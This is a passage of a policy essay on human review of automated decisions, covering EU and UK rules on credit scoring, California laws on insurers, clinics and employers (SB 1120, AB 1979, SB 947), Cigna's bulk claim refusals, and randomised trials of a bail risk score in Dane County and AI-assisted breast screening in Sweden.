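Auditors could run a better test by adding 40 invented applications to her pile, each from a reliable borrower whose score is low only because of a visible mistake, such as a debt owed by someone else with the same name. If she reverses 36 of them, she is evidently reading the files, and her 1 per cent override rate suggests that few of the real applications contained mistakes she could see. If she reverses only one, the low override rate is weak evidence that the scores are good.

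This shows only whether she catches the kinds of mistake that auditors think to plant and that appear in the file. The officer who reviewed Deanna Amato's Robodebt file corrected a wrong date, so he or she would have passed a test that used wrong dates but failed a test of the averaging. If the scoring formula is unfair to, say, people who recently moved to the country, a file with a correct address and a low score may look normal.

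The bank could also wait to see who repays, but it would never learn whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can follow the ten low scorers whom the officer approved, but she picked them because they looked promising, so their repayment record is a poor guide to the other 990. To get a fair estimate, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of low scorers. If the scores predicted that 30 of 100 such borrowers would default and only 12 did, the scores would overestimate the risk, and an officer who almost never overrode them would be approving mistaken refusals. But this experiment would cost the bank money and leave some borrowers with debts they can't repay.

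Setting a minimum override rate would be the wrong response to these difficulties, because an officer who had to reverse 5 per cent of refusals could reach the target by picking 50 files at random.

### The right to an explanation after 2025

The CJEU's next major ruling on credit scoring concerned what companies must tell people. Its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, notes that she was refused even though her credit score was good.

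The CJEU ruled on 27 February 2025 that the explanation must enable the customer to understand and challenge the automated decision. According to a summary by CDBF, *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, the company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer, but need not hand over the algorithm. A formula would be of little use to most customers. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell a customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data. For example, an agency could tell her that she would have passed if it had not recorded a missed payment in 2022. She could then check her bank statements and dispute the entry.

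A company can still claim that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, but it can't settle the question itself. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. SCHUFA had given OQ only her score and a general outline of the method, and had decided for itself that the rest was secret.

With an explanation of this kind, the customer can check the facts behind the prediction, though she still can't prove that she would have paid her phone bill.

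### The proposal to loosen Article 22

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The Commission wanted to rewrite Article 22 so that it set out when companies may automate decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. It also wanted to widen the contract exception, so that a company could claim an automated decision was "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records the package's history.

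The second change matters more in practice. A bank can nearly always ask an officer to consider a loan application, so the contract exception covers very little if automation counts as necessary only when a human couldn't make the decision. Without that condition, the exception could cover most online lending, though customers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards. The change would help banks more clearly than it would help SCHUFA, which has no contract with the people it scores.

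In a first draft of their position in February 2026, the governments of the EU's member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, rejected the Commission's change to the rules on automated decisions, according to netzpolitik.org's *Datenschutz-Reform*. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). Business lobbyists complained in *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), an April letter in the German parliament's lobby register, that the Council's second draft was practically the same as the existing Article 22.

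By June the governments had moved partly back towards the Commission's position. The preamble in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a draft negotiating mandate, again describes Article 22 as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it accepts the Commission's point that, for contracts, a company may automate a decision even if a person could make it. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, criticised the Council's approach to the whole package from the opposite side to EDRi. He argued that the Council trimmed the law itself, expanded the preamble and left regulators more room to interpret both.

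The Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text. Until they adopt one, Article 22 remains in force as the CJEU interpreted it in the SCHUFA case.

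### The British approach

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened Article 22 further than the Council's June draft would. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally automate significant decisions without one of the three exceptions. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data. Organisations must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

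The Act is stricter about what counts as human involvement. It treats a decision as solely automated if no person had a "meaningful" part in it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Bank A could not safely rely on the officer's signature on 990 refusals to avoid the safeguards. It would need evidence that she had really considered those refusals, such as the results of the planted files.

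British law now focuses less on whether a machine may decide and more on what a person can do about the result. This works well for people who know that the decision against them was automated and have time to object, but less well for people like Amato, who found out about her debt only after the government had taken her tax refund.

### Human oversight under the AI Act

Neither version of Article 22 specifies what a human reviewer needs in order to do the job well. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, a separate law passed in 2024, goes into more detail. It applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

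- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements are sensible, and authority is perhaps the most important, because an officer who needs her manager's permission for every override will soon stop asking. But a person can know about automation bias and still be influenced by it. Article 14 also requires that the officer be able to override the system, but it doesn't require anyone to test whether she does so when she should.

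Nobody can yet see how well the article works for credit scoring, because the high-risk rules have been postponed. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but both the Council and the Parliament wanted a delay, as Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* explains. Digital Policy Alert records that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. Stand-alone systems such as credit scoring now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028.

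Article 14 is also narrower than Article 22 in that the AI Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, whereas Article 22 covers automated processing of any kind. A European version of Robodebt would probably fall outside Article 14, because dividing a year's pay by 26 is a rule written by people.

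## California's rules on denying care and firing workers

When an American health insurer refuses to pay for a test on medical grounds, a doctor usually signs the refusal, which implies that the doctor considered the patient. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest health insurers, had signed hundreds of thousands of refusals without opening the patients' files. California has since passed laws about what people must do when software recommends refusing care, treating a patient or firing a worker.

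### Cigna's batches of refusals

Cigna's system, PXDX (short for procedure-to-diagnosis), used a list of the tests and treatments that the company accepted for each illness. Software compared claims with the list and flagged any mismatch. According to former employees, Cigna's doctors then rejected the flagged claims in bulk with an electronic signature, and one former doctor said that rejecting fifty claims took ten seconds.

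Company documents showed that the company refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At five minutes each, the claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or full-time work for more than seventy doctors over the two months. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, rejected 121,000 claims in January and February. Working forty hours a week on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

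Software can reliably check whether a diagnosis appears on the list for a given test, which is a data request, but whether a particular patient needed the test is a medical judgement. As in the Robodebt scheme, the company used the answer to a data request as if it settled a judgement, except that here a doctor signed it.

One of the claims Dopke refused was for a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, although the test had confirmed that he lacked vitamin D. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently looked at the records, but that doesn't help much if the reviewer then applies an unreasonable rule.

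Cigna estimated that only 5 per cent of people would appeal against a PXDX refusal. At that rate, 285,000 of 300,000 refusals would stand without anyone examining them.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so no patient lost care. The last point is fair, although a patient who has just paid an unexpected bill may decline the next test. Cigna did not answer detailed questions about the numbers, and it is unclear how many claims the system approved. Two members later sued in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they allege that Cigna broke state rules requiring a thorough, fair and objective review of each claim.

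Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built PXDX, said that a proper review of a small claim could cost more than the bill. Before 2014, Cigna paid every claim for a certain nerve test without looking at the file. It then estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would let it refuse 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

Without quick refusals, insurers would therefore often have paid claims quickly rather than reviewed them carefully. If the law requires a real examination before a refusal but not before a payment, insurers will probably pay more small claims, including some for unnecessary tests. Muney considers that a waste, and policyholders would bear part of the cost. But under the old arrangement, individual patients bore the cost of mistakes, and most would never appeal.

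### Predicted recovery times and Medicare's trial

Patients' families are suing UnitedHealth, another large insurer, over a tool called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how long the patient will need care after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, the families allege that the company used these estimates to end payment for nursing care against the advice of patients' own doctors. UnitedHealth says that the tool guides care and does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to proceed. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true.

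The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed their refusals, and that more than 90 per cent of those appeals led to a reversal. If both figures are right, 10,000 refusals would produce 20 appeals and about 18 reversals. Those 18 are troubling, but they don't establish a 90 per cent error rate, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and nobody examined the other 9,980 refusals.

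Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, began its own trial, called WISeR, in six states in January 2026. Technology companies in the trial use AI to help screen requests for *prior authorisation*, the approval a doctor must get before providing a treatment. A licensed clinician must make any refusal on medical grounds, but the clinician works for a company that Medicare pays a share of the money it saves when the company prevents care it considers inappropriate.

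### What insurers must do under SB 1120

California passed SB 1120, its law on insurers, in 2024 (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Under this law, an AI system, algorithm "or other software tool" may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. The wording is broad enough to cover a fixed list such as PXDX, whereas the EU's AI Act excludes software that only applies rules written by people.

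Only a licensed doctor, or another licensed professional who is competent in the particular clinical issues, may decide that care isn't medically necessary. He or she must consider three kinds of evidence:

- the recommendation of the doctor or other provider who asked for the treatment;
- the patient's medical history;
- the patient's individual circumstances.

These rules also apply to reviews after treatment, so an insurer covered by the law could no longer have its doctors sign refusals without looking at the files. The insurer must give the treating doctor the name and direct telephone number of whoever was responsible for a refusal. The software may not base its own determinations solely on data about a group of patients, which people worry tools like nH Predict do. But nH Predict's critics are suing over Medicare Advantage plans, which are mainly subject to federal rules.

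The ban covers refusals, delays and changes but doesn't mention approvals. An insurer can apparently still use software to approve claims in seconds, which is what Cigna said PXDX was for. Treating approvals differently makes sense because a mistaken approval costs the insurer some money, while a mistaken refusal may leave a patient untreated.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, argues that an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's medical history and needs, according to his office. A doctor who never opens the patient's file doesn't understand them either, so having doctors involved, as Cigna already did, is not enough. The most useful part of the bill is therefore its list of what the doctor must consider.

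The law sets maximum times for a decision, such as five business days for an ordinary request and 72 hours for an urgent one, but no minimum time for reading the file. State regulators can inspect the software and must consider compliance in their regular surveys of health plans. If the software records how long each file was open, regulators could easily detect an average of 1.2 seconds, but they would have more trouble detecting a doctor who opens each file for a minute and always agrees with the software.

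### The weaker duty on clinics

Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1979 on 30 September 2026. The law concerns software that hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices use to support clinical decisions, for example by predicting which patients will deteriorate.

The draft of 23 April was stricter than the final law. According to the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026), it required clinics to ensure that no clinical decision rested solely on the software's output, and that a licensed professional *exercised* independent judgement when approving a decision based on that output. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), requires only "reasonable steps" to ensure that the professional *retains the ability* to exercise such judgement. A clinic might comply by giving every nurse an override button, even if the nurses had no time to use it.

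AB 1979 is stricter about work that requires a licence. Clinics may not let AI do such work independently or direct unlicensed staff to do it. They may still automate documentation and communication that involve no professional judgement, such as reminders and helping patients find information. This is close to the distinction between data requests and decisions. For example, a patient who asks for her latest potassium result is requesting a record, but whether that result is dangerous depends on her kidneys and medicines, so the exemption probably doesn't cover that question.

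### What counts as an automated decision system at work

Newsom also signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September. It restricts how employers use automated decision systems to discipline or fire people. A law-firm note in the National Law Review (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027, but section 1526.7 of the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), gives 1 July 2027.

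The law defines an automated decision system as a computational process that meets three conditions:

1. It derives from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI.
2. It produces a simplified output, such as a score, classification or recommendation.
3. Someone uses that output to assist or replace human discretion, with a material effect on people.

Calculators, databases and datasets do not count, and neither do spam filters and similar security tools.

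The exclusions broadly match the distinction between looking something up and judging it. A database that reports that an employee missed 14 shifts has returned a record, while software that labels her a "chronic absentee" has classified her. But if the company dismisses anyone who misses 14 shifts, the record determines whether she is dismissed as surely as the label would, just as the letting agency's seven-day rule determined who got a final notice. The statute doesn't settle whether the law covers this case. An employer might argue that it doesn't, because the company used only a database and a rule written by a manager. A worker could answer that applying the rule to everyone's records was data analytics.

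### One absence record under SB 947

Suppose a warehouse uses software to read the timecards of 400 employees and rate each for absenteeism. The software rates one woman "high" because she missed 14 shifts in three months, and it recommends dismissing her.

The employer cannot let the software dismiss her automatically, because SB 947 forbids relying solely on such a system for discipline or firing. If a manager relies *primarily* on the rating, the employer must direct a person to corroborate the decision. A signature alone is not enough under SB 947, whereas a company could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an officer sign every refusal.

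The statute allows the reviewer to use personnel files, evaluations, work samples, interviews or the data that the software itself used. This is less demanding than the requirement that PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* describes, in which managers must support the decision with other evidence, such as performance reviews.

If the reviewer counts the missed shifts on the timecards, she gets 14 and can report that the data support the rating. If she opens the personnel file, she finds that 12 of the 14 absences were approved medical leave. She should then conclude that the rating is misleading, and the employer may not use it to dismiss the employee. The law-firm note that gives the wrong starting date uses a similar case of protected leave to show the law working, which it does because the reviewer reads the employee's file. Checking only the timecards repeats the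 mistake of checking a Robodebt recipient's annual income against the tax record. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) described a version of the bill that would have required an independent investigation, which would have protected the employee better.

The ban applies to the rating, not to every dismissal, so the employer could still discipline her for the other two absences using separate evidence. Punishing her for protected leave would violate the leave laws, and using the software to do so would also violate SB 947.

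If the reviewer misses the leave, the woman receives a separate written notice when she learns that she has lost her job. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system, that a person reviewed and corroborated its output, whom she can contact, and that the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights. It doesn't have to include the data, but she can ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data, see the 14 absences and point out that 12 were leave. She could have corrected the error in a minute if someone had asked her before the dismissal. By the time she sees the data she is out of work, and SB 947 doesn't require the employer to hear an appeal.

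### What "primarily" leaves unsettled

The statute does not say what it means to rely "primarily" on a system, and a second note in the National Law Review predicts litigation over the term. Most of the protections, including corroboration, the notice and the description of the data, depend on that word.

Suppose the warehouse software rates ten of the 400 employees "high". A manager reads the ten files, talks to the supervisors and dismisses three people. She gives most weight to the files and interviews, so in one sense she relies primarily on them. But she never looks at the other 390 employees, some of whom may have worse records, and without the software the three might still have their jobs. A court could reasonably ask which evidence carried the most weight or whether the rating changed the result, and its conclusion could depend on which question it asked.

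Under the European test, whether a lender "draws strongly" on a score depends on how closely outcomes follow the score. That test would help only partly here, because the difference in outcomes is partly due to whom the manager investigated. She dismissed three of the ten flagged employees and none of the 390 others.

Under this wording, an employer that gathers plenty of outside evidence can argue that it did not rely primarily on the software and so doesn't have to notify the worker. That may be acceptable when the evidence is good, but the worker won't learn that software flagged her.

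The burden of proof offsets some of the uncertainty. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in its decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. That would be hard for an employer with no record of what its reviewer looked at. However, the clause is poorly drafted, because it begins by referring to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" while the rest of the law concerns discipline and termination. Deactivation usually means closing a platform worker's account, which earlier versions covered. An employer could argue that the burden does not shift when it fires someone, but a court may well treat the word as a leftover from those versions.

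Workers cannot enforce these duties directly because the bill gives them no private right of action, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026). The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the bill. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. The National Law Review's second note adds that workers may try to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees pursue penalties for breaches of the state's labour code. A union can waive the law's protections in a collective agreement if the waiver is explicit and the agreement offers protection from algorithmic management.

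### Why Newsom vetoed the earlier bill

McNerney's first attempt, SB 7, reached Newsom in 2025. The bill would have required employers to tell workers about automated systems before using them, and it covered independent contractors as well as employees. According to a third note in the National Law Review, it applied to virtually all employment decisions, including hiring and promotion.

Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. He agreed that employers could harm workers with these systems, but objected to notices about "even the most innocuous tools". He also opposed a ban on using customer ratings as the main input, because a company might use good ratings to reward its best staff. Elletson (2025) reports in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions* that the state's privacy agency was about to issue its own rules on automated decisions, and Newsom wanted to see how well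 they worked first.

SB 947 addressed several of these objections from the start, and legislators narrowed it again before it passed. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows the later cuts in its digests of successive versions.

| | SB 7, vetoed in 2025 | SB 947 in June 2026 | SB 947 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Yes | No | No |
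| Human check when relying primarily on software | Review using files, evaluations and work | Independent investigation | Corroboration, possibly from the software's own data |
| Workers' access to their data | Last 12 months | Copy of last 12 months | Description |
| Customer ratings as main input | Banned | Allowed | Allowed |

The June version also banned using predictions of a worker's behaviour, beliefs or intentions in employment decisions. The final law bans inferring protected characteristics, such as race or disability, and punishing workers for exercising their legal rights. An employer may apparently still rate workers by how likely they are to resign.

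Employers opposed both bills. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 7 regulated low-risk tools. It also said the bill would make contractors more expensive for small businesses, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. In its June objections to SB 947, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the coalition warned of heavy compliance costs and lawsuits over any misstep. It also argued that the bill would discourage companies from developing tools that could reduce bias in decisions.

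The complaint about costs is weaker against the final law. A company that fires fifty people a year and spends an hour checking each case needs fifty hours, far fewer than Cigna's 25,000. But SB 947 also covers discipline, which it does not define. A warehouse whose software issues thousands of warnings a month for slow work could face a real expense. It could have the software alert supervisors and let them decide whether to warn anyone, but it might still be relying "primarily" on the software.

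SB 947 lets employers use software that counts the same thing for everyone, which may be fairer than an evaluation by a supervisor who dislikes the worker. The bill requires a check when a biased or mistaken rating would get someone fired or disciplined.

There is little good evidence on how often software makes such decisions unaided. The bill's supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a commercial website, which is a rough guide at best. In it, 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers. Of those, 20 per cent let it make final decisions without human input, or 12 per cent of all managers surveyed. The Assembly analysis also describes a company whose van cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost their bonuses as a result. SB 947 might not have helped them, because it's unclear whether losing a bonus counts as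 discipline.

### What a reviewer needs in order to refuse

The Cigna case, earlier research and EU law together suggest that a review needs five conditions to be more than a formality: time, independent evidence, competence, authority to refuse and no penalty for refusing. The 1951 air-traffic report warned that people grow inattentive when they monitor machines for long periods. Zheng and colleagues argued that approval is substantive only if the approver can see the evidence and objections, ask for more checks and overrule the recommendation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act adds competence and training.

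Time is the easiest to measure. No medical skill would have let Dopke assess a patient in ten seconds.

Independent evidence must come from outside the system under review. The van company's reviewer would need the video, because the score alone wouldn't reveal the other car. Even a supervisor's evaluation may not be independent, because some workplace software shows managers productivity rankings on a dashboard, according to the Assembly analysis. If a supervisor writes "low productivity" after reading the ranking, an employer that uses her evaluation to corroborate the ranking counts the same evidence twice.

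A reviewer also needs enough competence to recognise that something is wrong, and the authority to stop the decision. The fifth condition is that careful review doesn't count against her afterwards. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. A doctor who opened every file would have looked unproductive beside colleagues who approved fifty refusals at a time, even if nobody had forbidden him to read the files.

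| Condition | SB 1120 (insurers) | AB 1979 (clinics) | SB 947 (employers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Maximum but no minimum | No rule | No rule |
| Independent evidence | Provider's recommendation, patient's history and circumstances | Not specified | Allowed but not required |
| Competence | Licensed and competent in the clinical issues | Licensed | "A human" |
| Authority to refuse | Only the clinician may deny care | "Reasonable steps" to preserve judgement | Employer can't use output that the reviewer finds wrong |
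| No penalty for refusing | Not addressed | Not addressed | Unclear for reviewers |

SB 1120 comes closest to meeting the conditions. SB 947 gives the reviewer real power once she finds an error, but an employer could appoint someone with no training and give her only the timecards. Its ban on retaliation protects employees who use their rights or help to enforce the law. A reviewer fired for refusing to corroborate a rating could argue that she was helping to enforce the law, though the statute doesn't mention reviewers.

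Meeting all five conditions would not guarantee good decisions. The second doctor in van Terheyden's case had the records, the qualifications and presumably the authority to approve payment, but he upheld the refusal.

### How reviewers end up with the blame

A reviewer who lacks these conditions still puts her name to the result. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the company behind it.

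Dopke's name was on van Terheyden's letter, but other people wrote the list, designed the batches and decided to count cases. She bore some blame because she could have declined to sign a statement about patients she hadn't considered. But replacing her would have changed little, since the next doctor would have received the same batches.

Some of California's safeguards could have a similar effect. Under SB 1120, a patient's doctor can argue with a named contact who is responsible for the decision. This is valuable if that person had time to think, but otherwise the insurer has only given the doctor someone to blame. Under SB 947, the dismissed worker reads that a person reviewed and corroborated the rating, so she may blame a junior employee who saw only the timecards, although the law fines the employer and not the reviewer. AB 1979 places its duties on clinics, but physicians are the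 only individuals it expressly subjects to a disciplinary board for violations.

Health workers have asked for protection from this. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) quotes an argument that health workers who use professional judgement should not be liable for AI errors, whether they follow the system or override it. Complete immunity would go too far, because it would give a nurse less reason to check for mistakes. It would be fairer to hold her responsible for ignoring evidence that she had the time and means to examine, and to hold her employer responsible for withholding the time or the means.

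AB 2575, a separate California bill, tries to protect clinicians who override or rely on the software. According to National Nurses United (2026), the Legislature passed it in 2026 and Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto it. In the version that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences considered in May, an employer could not retaliate against a worker "based solely on" her overriding the software or relying on it, but she would still have to meet the normal standard of care. The word "solely" weakens this protection too. If a nurse worked slowly because she kept checking the software, a hospital could discipline her for slowness and claim that her overrides were not the only reason.

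## Two randomised trials, in bail hearings and breast screening

California's laws on denied care and firing are based on the assumption that a qualified person who examines the evidence will decide better than software alone. Many people conclude more generally that a person should make the decision, using information from a machine. Researchers can test this by giving a decision-maker a machine's advice in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the rest. One such trial took place at bail hearings in Wisconsin, where a judge made every decision. In a larger trial, in Swedish breast screening, software made one of the decisions.

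### What the judge saw in Dane County

After an arrest in Dane County, a judge holds a short hearing and chooses mainly between a *signature bond* and cash bail. A person given a signature bond goes free without depositing money. Cash bail requires a deposit of a set amount with the court before release, and anyone who can't pay stays in jail.

A scoring formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates the risks of releasing a defendant before trial, using age and nine facts about criminal history, but not race or gender. It produces a six-level score for the risk of missing a court date, another for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A second formula combines these with local considerations, such as how much misconduct the county will tolerate, and recommends a signature bond or cash bail. Officials have therefore built a value judgement into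 the recommendation before the judge sees it.

In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from their own trial, which randomised whether the judge received the PSA's output. The table compares the judge's decisions with the PSA's recommendation, which the researchers could calculate even when the judge didn't see it.

| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
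|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the formula chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge rejected the formula's recommendation in 24.5 per cent of cases with the score available, and disagreed with it in 30.1 per cent of cases without seeing the score. The score therefore raised the rate of agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Cigna's override rates do not measure its software's effect on decisions, because nobody recorded what its doctors would have decided without it.

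Seeing the score changed which defendants had to pay cash bail more than it changed how many did. The judge demanded cash in about 25 per cent of cases, whether or not he or she saw the score. When the formula recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it 52 per cent of the time after seeing the recommendation and 43 per cent of the time without seeing it. When the formula recommended a signature bond, seeing the score made the judge slightly more lenient.

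### Outcomes that nobody can observe

The judge can make two kinds of mistake. A *false negative* is releasing someone on a signature bond who then misses court or commits a crime. A *false positive* is demanding cash from someone who would have done neither on a signature bond.

The court can count the false negatives from its own records but not the false positives, because nobody knows what a person held on cash bail would have done if released without it. Even someone who pays and goes free has money at stake, which may change how he behaves. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. A bank has the same problem with rejected loan applicants, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

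Random assignment partly solves this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people, of whom 800 would commit no crime if released on a signature bond. The researchers don't know this number, but they can expect it to be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases 600 of these 800 without the score and 620 with it, the judge has demanded cash unnecessarily from 200 people in the first group and 180 in the second, a difference of 20. If the number were 850, the figures would be 250 and 230, and the difference would still be 20.

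Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore measure how the score changed the number of false positives without knowing how many there were. They combine the two kinds of mistake in a single measure of loss:

loss = share of false negatives + *w* × share of false positives

Here *w* is how bad an unnecessary demand for cash is compared with a release that goes wrong. If *w* is 1, the loss is the share of decisions that were mistaken.

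The method depends on two assumptions. The arrestee must not know whether the judge saw the score, since that knowledge could affect his behaviour. The judge's decision in one case must not depend on scores from earlier cases. A judge who sees the score in half of all hearings might start to weigh cases as the formula does in the other half, which would hide some of the score's effect. The researchers used only first arrests partly to reduce this problem.

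Assessing the formula on its own is harder because the judge made every decision in the trial. In the group without the score, the judge released 195 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court's records show which of them behaved well. In another 89 cases, the formula recommended a signature bond but the judge demanded cash, so nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. The researchers therefore calculated a range for the formula, from the worst possible result to the best.

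### Judge alone, judge with the score, and score alone

Giving the judge the score made no statistically significant difference to the share of mistaken decisions. It also made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes.

The formula alone would have done worse than the judge. It would have led to unnecessary cash bail for more people, especially non-white arrestees, without reliably preventing more misconduct. It recommended cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, compared with the judge's 25 per cent.

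Whether the judge or the formula is better depends on *w*, how bad an unnecessary demand for cash is relative to a missed court date or a crime. For missed court dates, the data favour the judge if *w* is at least 1.63. For violent crime, they favour the judge if *w* is at least 0.35. Below those values, the data don't show which is better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tried values from 0.01 to 100 and found none at which the data favoured the formula.

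The violent-crime result is a slightly unfair test of the formula. Only about 5 per cent of the cases involved a new violent crime, and this measure counts someone who would skip court but hurt nobody as a false positive. Any rule that requires cash from a third of arrestees will look excessive by this measure. The results for missed court dates and new crimes are a better test of a formula meant to prevent all three.

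The researchers also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024, and asked it to decide. Like the formula, it was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall. This is a reason not to let Llama 3 make bail decisions, but it is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026.

They then looked for cases where the score might help and concluded that the judge should see it only when nearly all the risk indicators were high. This rule would reduce mistaken decisions by about one percentage point.

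These interim results cover about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, all from one county, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. They offer limited support for leaving the decision with the judge, but they don't show any benefit from giving the judge the machine's output.

### The argument that algorithms decide better than judges

A common objection to reserving decisions for people is that they often decide worse than algorithms. Judges can be tired or inconsistent, and two judges may treat the same defendant differently. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) made an influential version of this argument in *Human decisions and machine predictions*, concluding that an algorithm could detain fewer people before trial with no increase in crime.

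They also had to deal with selective labels but had no trial, so they relied on courts assigning cases to judges more or less by chance, and on some judges releasing more people than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 per cent of defendants and a strict judge 80 per cent. The records show how everyone released by the lenient judge behaved. Researchers can use the algorithm to pick the riskiest of those people to detain, until only 80 per cent of the lenient judge's defendants remain free. If those who remain free commit fewer crimes than the people the strict judge released, the algorithm is better than the strict judge at identifying who is dangerous.

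This conclusion is compatible with the Dane County results, mainly because the two studies set the threshold for detention differently. Kleinberg and colleagues held either detention or crime constant, whereas the Dane County formula recommended cash much more often than the judge imposed it. Suppose a judge demands cash from 250 of 1,000 arrestees. An algorithm that ranks risk better than the judge could pick a different 250 and prevent more crime, or pick 200 and prevent as much. But if officials set it to pick 360, most of the additional people would probably have behaved well anyway, and the algorithm could make more mistakes than the judge despite its better ranking.

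The algorithms also differed. Kleinberg and colleagues trained theirs on a large set of past cases, so it could find combinations of facts that predicted misconduct. The PSA applies a fixed formula to a short list of factors. A learned algorithm could outperform a judge in one city while a simple formula does worse than a judge in another.

Neither study let an algorithm decide anyone's bail. The Dane County trial randomly assigned whether the judge saw the score, which makes its comparison of decisions with and without the score particularly credible. The earlier work relied on the stronger assumption that lenient and strict judges handled similar defendants, and it could not show how police, lawyers or defendants would respond if an algorithm made the decisions.

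The objection still matters. If using an algorithm could reduce detention without increasing crime, leaving the decision to judges would keep some people in jail unnecessarily, which would be a serious harm to accept for the sake of having a person in charge. Showing judges the algorithm's score might not prevent this, because a judge who disagrees with it in a quarter of cases may undo much of the benefit.

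Kleinberg and colleagues also framed their result in a way that avoids a difficult value judgement. People disagree about how many harmless defendants a court should jail to prevent one crime, but almost everyone would prefer fewer detentions with no more crime, unless the remaining detentions fell more heavily on one group. When officials have to trade detentions against crime, better predictions can inform their decision, but they still have to judge how much each matters.

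### The decision that MASAI delegated

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, software first scored each mammogram for cancer risk. Mammograms with low or intermediate scores then went to one radiologist and those with high scores went to two, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The software also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

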